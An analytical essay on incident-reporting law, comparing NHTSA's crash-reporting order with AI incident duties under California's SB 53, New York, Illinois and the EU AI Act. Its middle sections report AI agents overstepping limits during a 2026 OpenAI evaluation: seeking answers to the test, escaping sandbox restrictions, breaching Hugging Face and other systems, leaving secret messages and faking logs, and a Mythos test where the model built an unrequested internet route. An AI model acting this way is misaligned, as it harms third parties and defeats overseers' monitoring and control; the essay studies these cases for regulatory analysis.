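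Cruise filed its one-day and ten-day reports, but neither mentioned the dragging. Cruise disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. NHTSA had found the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise (SFist (2024)). Cruise said it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith and had supplied more detail across four reports.

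In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, report regularly on its operations and meet officials every quarter (Insurance Journal, 2024). Two months later it went beyond its earlier good-faith explanation and admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Such agreements let a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. Prosecutors credited Cruise with promptly investigating itself and offering to cooperate, according to Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*.

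The fines were small compared with Cruise's other losses. California suspended its licence for driverless cars, and the company replaced its leadership and laid off about a quarter of its staff (Fortune (2024)). It also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (ABC7 News, *NHTSA* (2024)). The crash itself contributed to these losses, so they can't all be attributed to the omission. Still, a company deciding whether to leave out a damaging detail probably has more to fear from losing its licence than from the fine.

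NHTSA caught the omission partly because it already knew about the crash and could ask for the recording. Cruise supplied the recording, but a company can leave out facts much less easily when it hands over video than when it writes a summary.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla, which had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla should have reported most of them within one or five days of receiving notice. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 reports, many of which Tesla had sent in a single batch. Tesla blamed a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

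Whether Tesla broke the order depends on when it had notice of a crash. If a faulty part stopped a car from transmitting, Tesla may have received nothing. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to flag a crash, Tesla seems to have had notice, because the order counts information received in any form. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asks about both possibilities. It requests a list of system outages since 2021, an account of faults in the cars' communication modules, and the date an employee first learned of certain crashes. It also asks why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper had covered and Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver.

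NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty. A technical failure is plausible, because a company that wanted to hide crashes would have had little reason to file the reports at all. But a company also has little incentive to quickly repair software that mainly produces more crash reports.

Another inquiry shows that a missing crash report can delay both a safety fix and an investigation. Tesla reported a fatal November 2023 crash in June 2024, and the next day began work on an update to help its cars recognise when glare or dust was obscuring their cameras. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million cars, prompted by this crash and three others Tesla had reported. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records Tesla's analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes under review. Tesla also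 told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to underreporting.

A company that fails to report on time can face a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 200 days late could bring a penalty of up to about $5.6 million, several times what Cruise paid NHTSA for several incomplete reports. The maximum penalties are large enough to make reporting worthwhile even if the chance of discovery is low, but companies will judge the risk partly by what NHTSA actually collects.

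### Cars that transmit more produce more reports

A robotaxi company monitors its cars constantly and usually learns of a crash at once. A carmaker whose customers use a Level 2 system may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

Ford learned late of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. It found out about one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and about one in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called, according to Consumer Reports (2026), which drew on an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB (2026) found that the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag going off. Ford benefited from not looking for these signs, though there is no evidence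 that it designed its data collection to avoid reporting.

Uneven detection makes comparisons between companies misleading. Suppose one maker's cars have 1,000 reportable crashes a year and transmit data on 95% of them, while another's have 2,000 but the maker learns of only 20%. The first files 950 reports and the second 400. NHTSA warns about this problem on its website. It also doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. In 2026 it declined to require mileage data, saying it uses the reports to find defects rather than to rank companies.

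NHTSA's forecasts suggest that many Level 2 crashes go unreported. NHTSA expects about 2,800 five-day reports a year on automated driving systems and about 3,700 on Level 2 systems, even though Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and driverless fleets are far smaller. The totals are close partly because of the extra reports of towed vehicles and the long hours robotaxis spend among pedestrians in city traffic. But we would also expect close totals if carmakers never learn of many Level 2 crashes.

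Consumer Reports wants to require any company technically able to receive crash data to identify and report crashes. NHTSA replied that notice already includes information from any source, but a company that has received no information still doesn't have to report. Under Consumer Reports' proposal, a carmaker could escape the duty by selling cars that transmit less. A minimum standard for what every car must record and transmit would prevent this. The NTSB lists the lack of a federal data-recording requirement among the safety problems its investigation found.

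### Checking reports against other records

NHTSA compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints from drivers, but it has declined to require independent verification. It argues that verification would delay the reports, which are valuable mainly because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. This is a good reason not to check each report before a company files it, but checking a sample afterwards would not cause that delay.

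Police records miss many crashes. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage are never reported to the police. An officer at the scene can see that a robotaxi has no driver, but can't tell by looking at an ordinary car whether its Level 2 system was on 20 seconds before impact. Insurance claims should reveal some crashes that the police miss, because people want their repairs paid for, but insurers also have trouble establishing what the system was doing. For Level 2 cars, the decisive evidence is usually the data in the car or on the maker's servers.

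Researchers could estimate underreporting by matching crash reports with police or insurance records, as the Michigan researchers did with hospital records. This is difficult with the public data because NHTSA withholds the last six characters of each vehicle's identification number and the day of the crash, and companies may ask it to keep their description of the crash confidential. NHTSA has the full details, so it could do the matching itself.

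Video and complaints are more useful for events that the order doesn't cover. By December 2025, NHTSA had identified 80 traffic violations in its investigation of Teslas using the company's Full Self-Driving system. Of these, 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from the media, according to Electrek (2026). These figures don't show that Tesla failed to report, since running a red light without hitting anything is not a crash. The only evidence with a petition about Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones was three links to video footage (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

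Some serious problems therefore fall outside a trigger based on crashes. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that in 2026 the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for five minutes could cause a patient's death without a crash. NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

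### What carries over to general AI systems

Naming the companies that must report would work for the largest AI developers, because there are few of them. A regulator could also require companies to report unverified allegations and update the reports later, and it could demand the underlying logs, as NHTSA demanded Cruise's video.

An equivalent of the 30-second window would also be useful for AI incidents. Suppose an AI agent prepares a payment to the wrong account and an employee approves it without checking. A rule based on who took the last step would attribute the error to the employee and leave the agent out of the data. The agent would be included if the rule covered any AI contribution within a set period before the event. Choosing that period would be harder than for cars, because an error in computer code may cause no harm for months, and a long window would include many events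 that the AI had little to do with.

A crash has a place, a time and usually witnesses, and it leaves a damaged vehicle with an identification number. But someone who loses money because of faulty advice may not know that an AI system produced it, let alone which model, and there may be no police report or hospital record to compare with the developer's account. Incident-reporting duties for general AI models therefore have to define events that outsiders will find much harder to recognise.

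A developer that runs a model on its own servers is much like a robotaxi company, because it can keep detailed records of what the model does. If it releases the model's weights for anyone to download, it is more like a carmaker whose cars transmit no data, and it may learn of harm only from complaints or the news. When a developer uses a model internally, it can keep good records, but few people witness an incident, so a regulator may have no reason to ask for the log.

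## What counts as a reportable AI incident

AI models have no event as easy to recognize as a car crash, so lawmakers have defined reportable incidents by the harm that follows or by how the model behaves. California, New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition, and the European Union has a different one. Only the Californian and European reporting duties are in force so far.

### California's definition

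SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, treats any of these as a critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

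A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

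These numbers are high for a duty to file a short report. If criminals used a frontier model to make a chemical weapon, and exactly 50 people died or were seriously injured, the developer would apparently not have to report it to California, because nobody would have stolen the weights or lost control of the model, and the law requires more than 50 victims.

The 15-day reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This shorter deadline applies only if the event is already a critical safety incident. If a model has escaped its developer's control and is about to hurt someone, the event doesn't qualify until someone gets hurt, unless it also meets the conditions on deception.

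The report only needs to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Members of the public can also file reports, through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

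### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition as California's law. The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in who receives the reports. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes them as a de facto national standard.

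| | California | New York | Illinois | EU, for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief | Not specified in the Act |
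| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline in the Act |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose engineers see strong signs on 1 March that a model has deceived its monitors, and managers confirm it on 1 May. In Illinois, the report would be due on 4 March if the signs were enough for a reasonable belief. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 1 May, which would make the report due on 16 May.

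The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) is less clear than Illinois's rule. It joins the two starting points with "or" and doesn't specify which applies if they fall on different days. A developer would probably argue for the later one.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". These providers must keep records of serious incidents and tell the regulator about them "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

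- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning particular setups that use a model. After the release of ChatGPT, they added duties covering the models themselves but did not adapt the definition, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

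Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. The European Commission's draft guidance on that article does not cover the duty for models, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Model developers instead have the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI and a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

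### Words that leave the developer room

The developer is usually the first to decide whether an event meets either definition. Several phrases give it a choice.

| Phrase | Law | What the developer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Materially" | States | How large the model's part in the harm was, or how much the risk rose |
| "Loss of control" | States | When control ended, since the laws don't define the phrase |
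| "Deceptive techniques" | States | Whether the model hid something or merely used every means available |
| "Outside of the context of an evaluation" | States | What the test was for |
| "No meaningful human oversight" | States | Whether the people in charge were really supervising |
| "Discovering" | California | When it knew enough |
| "Directly or indirectly" | EU | How long a chain of causes still counts |
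| "Serious", "irreversible" | EU | How bad the damage was and whether anyone can undo it |
| "Without undue delay" | EU | How long it may investigate first |

A developer can use the word "materially" as a reason not to report. "Directly or indirectly" is also vague, but it broadens the duty, because a developer can't escape it by showing that someone else took the last step. If a model's faulty advice leads a technician to disable a hospital's power supply and a patient dies, the EU definition probably applies, but the state definition does not unless someone had lost control of the model.

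The laws also treat property differently. SB 53 includes intangible property, so stolen data can count toward the $1 billion threshold. According to LawAI, "property" in the EU definition seems to mean physical objects. EU law requires far less damage than SB 53, but it may not cover the kind that hacking usually causes.

### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a test case for both definitions. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for the answers to the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran on several models, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

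| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage, then resumes evaluations |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about its own systems |
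| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |
| 10 August | A Cal OES official tells legislators that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face was the first to detect and stop the attack on its systems. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack and that it had told law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible. A victim can therefore be a second source of information about an AI incident even if it cannot identify the developer. If Hugging Face had used California's portal, Cal OES would have learned about the attack but not which company to question.

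OpenAI made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The announcement presumably helped OpenAI interpret its own records. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it added that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the attack and that it was notifying the services' owners.

If SB 53 had covered the breach, OpenAI's reporting deadline would have depended on when it "discovered" the incident. The deadline would have been 4 August if counted from 20 July, or 20 July if counted from 5 July, when OpenAI opened a security incident over the agents' earlier activity. If counted from late May, it would have passed before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI says the people handling the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May, or why it mattered. A large company can hold most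 of the relevant facts before anyone puts them together, and a deadline that runs from discovery gives it little reason to put them together sooner.

Outsiders can't easily check these dates. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the breach. The public account of what OpenAI knew in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

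### Why California received no report

The breach caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm, so three of California's four categories clearly did not apply. The fourth covers deceptive models. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the breach against each of that category's conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and found it unclear whether the breach met any of them.

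They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company knew yet whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Commentators also disagree about whether the evaluation exclusion applied. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion did not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether the models would deceive their developer or attack a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.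 Some of the earlier activity also took place during training, which the exclusion does not mention.

The last condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. A developer could have cited those statements to justify a report. Cal OES's conclusion is also defensible. When a trigger supports both answers, whether an incident is reported depends heavily on the developer's willingness to report it.

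Excluding some evaluations is reasonable. A developer that tests for deception should sometimes find it, and if developers had to report every positive result, some might test less. But the developer also designs the test and writes down its purpose, so it could describe an evaluation as a search for "any unsafe behaviour" and then argue that it had set out to elicit whatever happened. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

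A model can also do more than a test asks of it. KQED describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, but arguably not for the route to the internet. The test could therefore fall partly inside and partly outside an exclusion of this kind, even before considering whether the model was deceptive.

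Cal OES defended the narrow rule after the August hearing. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report on "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a reasonable limit. If a criminal tricks an OpenAI employee into revealing a password, the public would learn nothing about the safety of AI models from a report, and many such reports could make the important ones harder to find. But at Hugging Face the models carried out the attack, and a rule could cover attacks by models without covering stolen passwords. A report with four short items would also have taken OpenAI very little effort.

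The bill's supporters do not seem to have wanted this gap at first. A California State Senate press release gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report. The amendments that narrowed the bill added a death-or-injury requirement to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer.

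OpenAI did not need to relabel anything to stay outside this definition, so the missing report suggests a legal gap more than avoidance. OpenAI's public disclosure supports that view only modestly, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement, and OpenAI may have expected the connection to become public. A spokesperson cited by KQED said OpenAI also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

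The high threshold makes it hard to tell whether other developers comply. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also observed that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for a report. If almost no reports are expected, a regulator can learn almost nothing from their absence. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but LawAI points out that they choose how thorough those assessments are. A developer can therefore limit what the state learns by doing less thorough assessments.

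California could still act without a report. The attorney general announced an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). But both steps followed a public disclosure, and neither would help with an incident that the state never hears about.

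### Whether EU law required a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but it isn't clear that the company had to. On a literal reading of the Act, the only outcome that could apply is serious harm to property. If property means only physical objects, OpenAI had no duty to report, because the agents damaged nothing physical.

LawAI favours a broader reading based on the purpose of the duty, which is to tell the regulator about dangers only the developer can see. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by treating serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Their examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, which would cover the Hugging Face incident.

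That inference is a little weak. A model that copies its own weights still breaches the security around the model itself, so it doesn't follow that an attack on another company's servers is "related to the model" in the same sense. The Code of Practice gives LawAI better support, because it asks signatories to report if their model's involvement led, directly or indirectly, to a serious cybersecurity breach, whoever the victim was. But neither the code nor the guidelines bind the courts, and a developer that hasn't signed the code could rely on the literal wording of the Act.

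Another difficulty is that the Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the breach. LawAI's answer relies on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model whose agents took part, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once this model brought the incident within the Act, the "relevant information" in OpenAI's report had to include the unreleased model too. This is persuasive, since a report that left out the main attacker would be of little use. But if only unreleased models had been involved, a developer would have a much stronger case for not reporting the incident.

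The EU definition does not exclude what happens during evaluations. LawAI adds that the Act requires developers to test their models against attacks, so switching off safeguards for a test does not exempt the results from the law.

OpenAI's report does not show which reading the company accepts. The company may have believed the law required a report, or it may have filed one as a precaution. Its handling of other incidents suggests that it did not consistently follow the broader reading.

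### Incidents that surfaced later

Several earlier incidents became public only after the Hugging Face breach.

| Incident in 2026 | What the agents did | What is known about reports |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | Took over a dormant site and exchanged messages on it | OpenAI filed an EU report, but the Commission won't give the date |
| RubyGems, May | Flooded a registry of shared code with hundreds of packages | OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office |
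| Australian Medicare portal, June | Breached a government health portal | Australia learned of it in September, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office |

Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had used the German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leadership had known for weeks. Whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay" depends on the date of its EU report, which the Commission has withheld.

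It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki incident at all. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown measurable harm. TNW argues that the Code of Practice sets no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways its developer did not intend but causes no concrete damage. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident either. Yet the incident may be more useful to a regulator than many harmful ones, because it was an early sign that agents were finding ways to communicate without permission.

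The RubyGems case is a more serious test of the EU duty, since some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report it. Under the literal reading, OpenAI would not have had to report it, because stolen credentials are not physical property, but it might have had to under the Commission's reading if the breach was "serious".

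The Medicare case shows that the victim of an incident can also be left uninformed. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". None of the four AI laws compared here requires a developer whose model attacks an organisation to notify that organisation. A report to the AI Office in Brussels would not necessarily have reached the Australian government.

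OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after making the connection, when the victim had already gone public. It took much longer to acknowledge incidents that nobody had yet traced to it. Amir, Levi and Livne found a similar pattern among American companies, which disclosed cyberattacks when investors already suspected something. But OpenAI re-examined old records with better monitoring tools after July, and may have discovered some of the earlier incidents only then. A regulator would need to know when OpenAI's staff first recognised each incident to distinguish delayed disclosure from late discovery. The Reuters reporting suggests there was at least some delay in disclosing the wiki incident.

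Mission Local reports that models at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and that both companies later disclosed this. In July, before Meta's disclosure, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed such failures. The other developers may have reported nothing because their models were better contained, because they weren't looking for such failures, or because they had decided not to disclose them.

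### One incident or many

An AI model can run as thousands of agents at once, each working on a different task. If they share a fault, the law has to treat the results as one incident or many. The state laws don't define "incident", and the number of incidents in the Hugging Face breach is different for each unit a regulator might use.

| Unit | Number in the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Connected series of events | 1 |
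| OpenAI models involved | At least 2 |
| Outside services affected | At least 5, counting Hugging Face and the four services whose accounts the agents used |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |

SB 53 partly addresses how to count incidents. It requires a report on any critical safety incident that involves "one or more" of a developer's models, so an attack that involves two models may need only one report. The law doesn't settle whether several victims or several attacks count as one incident or more than one.

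Whether related events count as one incident or many can decide whether a report is due. Suppose copies of an agent escape their users' control at 25,000 businesses because of the same fault, and each business loses $50,000. The total loss of $1.25 billion exceeds the threshold in California's SB 53 if it comes from a "single incident". If each business is a separate incident, each loss is far below the threshold. To avoid reporting, a developer would only have to describe the events separately, whereas an employer avoiding a layoff rule has to split up the layoff itself. SB 53 has no rule for aggregating incidents that would prevent this.

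A developer that has already filed a report has the opposite incentive, to group new harms with the first incident. If it finds four more victims a month later and treats them as part of that incident, all three states allow it to amend its report but don't require it to. If they are separate incidents that each meet the definition, it must file four new reports. Grouping harms into one incident helps a regulator reach a harm threshold, but can leave it with less information after the first report.

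Penalties also depend on how incidents are counted. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a developer's first violation is failing to report a single incident with five victims, the maximum is $1 million. If a court treats the harm to each victim as a separate incident and a separate violation, the maximum is $13 million.

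The EU has a similar problem with AI systems. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that one system causes one event. It gives the example of pricing software at German fuel stations, where programs reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between the owners. This could happen without any program malfunctioning, so each provider could believe it had nothing to report.

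Incidents made up of small, harmless-looking steps raise the same difficulty. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split the work into tasks that each seemed innocent and gave them to Anthropic's model Claude. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that such an attack would not clearly be reportable under the draft guidance, because the harm came from the tasks in combination.

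Grouping events by common cause would deal with many of these cases, but a developer often doesn't know the cause by the deadline. OpenAI took more than a month after its first disclosure to publish a full account of the Hugging Face breach. Under a 72-hour rule, a developer would have to make a provisional count and correct it later, but none of the three state laws requires the correction.

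## Compute, revenue and release thresholds in AI rules

A developer has to report an AI incident only if the law covers both the developer and the model involved. In California, coverage depends mainly on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties also depend on a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. Other duties begin only when a developer releases a model, and some begin when a model meets a condition that the developer wrote.

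### Who the laws cover

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model and intends to use enough operations to cross the threshold. It can therefore have duties before the model exists. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is "large" if it also passed the revenue threshold in the previous calendar year.

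Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, quotes the law's penalty clause, which applies only to large frontier developers. So a developer with $400 million in revenue must report an incident, but that clause sets no fine if it doesn't.

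The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Many companies modify models that others trained. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, such a company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a company could use almost 10^26 more without counting as a provider. That is almost ten times the amount that would bring a newly trained model under the Act's systemic-risk rules. The limit is a reasonable measure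 of how much the company changed the model, but a proportionally small change can add a dangerous ability.

California has no one-third rule. A startup that lightly fine-tunes a very large model is not a frontier developer, because the company itself must have used more than 10^26 operations. This spares small firms but leaves a possible gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds another 8 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company does. The law combines affiliates' revenue but has no similar provision for compute. A court might still treat the two companies as a single developer. There is no sign that anyone has tried splitting training this way.

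### How the revenue threshold rose

SB 53 had no revenue test when it reached the State Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025. According to its analysis for that month's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), the committee proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening startups. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. A second committee analysis lists the increase among several changes meant to answer opponents' concerns.

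When legislators raised the revenue threshold, they also added the lighter set of duties, so the change brought some developers under the law while reducing the duties of others. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the committee's July version, but must now produce a short transparency report and incident reports. A developer with $300 million would have had the full set of duties and now has only the lighter ones. Splitting the duties also makes the increase at each threshold smaller, which should weaken the incentive to stay below it.

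Few developers are likely to hold down their revenue to avoid SB 53, because a growing company would have to turn away customers every year to escape the cost of writing and following a framework. The more serious weakness of the revenue threshold is that revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but sells nothing does not count as a large frontier developer, however powerful its model. The threshold also takes effect late. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028.

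Another change in September made the thresholds harder to update. The July version let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, but not extend it to poorly funded developers or those well behind the frontier. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions and makes recommendations each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to act on them.

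### Which operations count

Two developers can reach similar capabilities in different ways. Suppose one trains a model in a single large run. The other starts with a smaller base model and improves it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This second developer also trains its model on answers written by a more capable "teacher" model, a technique called distillation.

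| Operations, in units of 10^25 | Single large run | Smaller base model | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 12 | 5 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 3 | Counts | Counts |
| Training on the teacher's answers | 0 | 1 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating those answers | 0 | 2 | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 15 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
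| Total under SB 53 | 12 | 9 | Threshold: 10 | |
| Total under the EU AI Act | 12 | 11 | | Threshold: 1 |

The second model falls below California's threshold by one unit. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but does not mention computing power used to produce training data. The preamble to the EU AI Act expressly includes generating synthetic data. If California counted the same way, the second model would be a frontier model too.

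Neither law clearly counts the operations used to train the teacher model. One reason not to count them is that a developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to train it. But the student model gains some of the teacher's capabilities. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 also set a cost threshold for fine-tuning, which was $10 million at the average market price of cloud computing, adjusted each year for inflation, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

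If the second developer trained the teacher itself, it is already a frontier developer. The student is still not a frontier model, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases the student or report incidents that involve only the student. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

Reinforcement learning raises a smaller question about which computation counts as training. Much of the computation goes into generating the model's attempts, many of which are then discarded. A developer could argue that only the operations that adjust the weights are "training". The wording of SB 53 favours counting both, because it includes the computing power used for reinforcement learning without separating generating attempts from adjusting weights.

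### Capable models below the threshold

The distinction between frontier models and other models has become less useful as developers get more capability from each operation. For example, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, so the total is not low because later stages of training were left out.

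The lower compute use also doesn't look like avoidance. A company designing models to escape the law would want to use as much compute as it could without crossing the threshold, so its models would cluster just below 10^26. The post quotes Anthropic as saying that many of its models used "considerably less". Anthropic had also supported SB 53, and a commenter on the post infers that its largest models probably exceed the threshold, which would make it a frontier developer anyway. Efficiency is enough to explain the lower compute use, since it saves a company money on chips.

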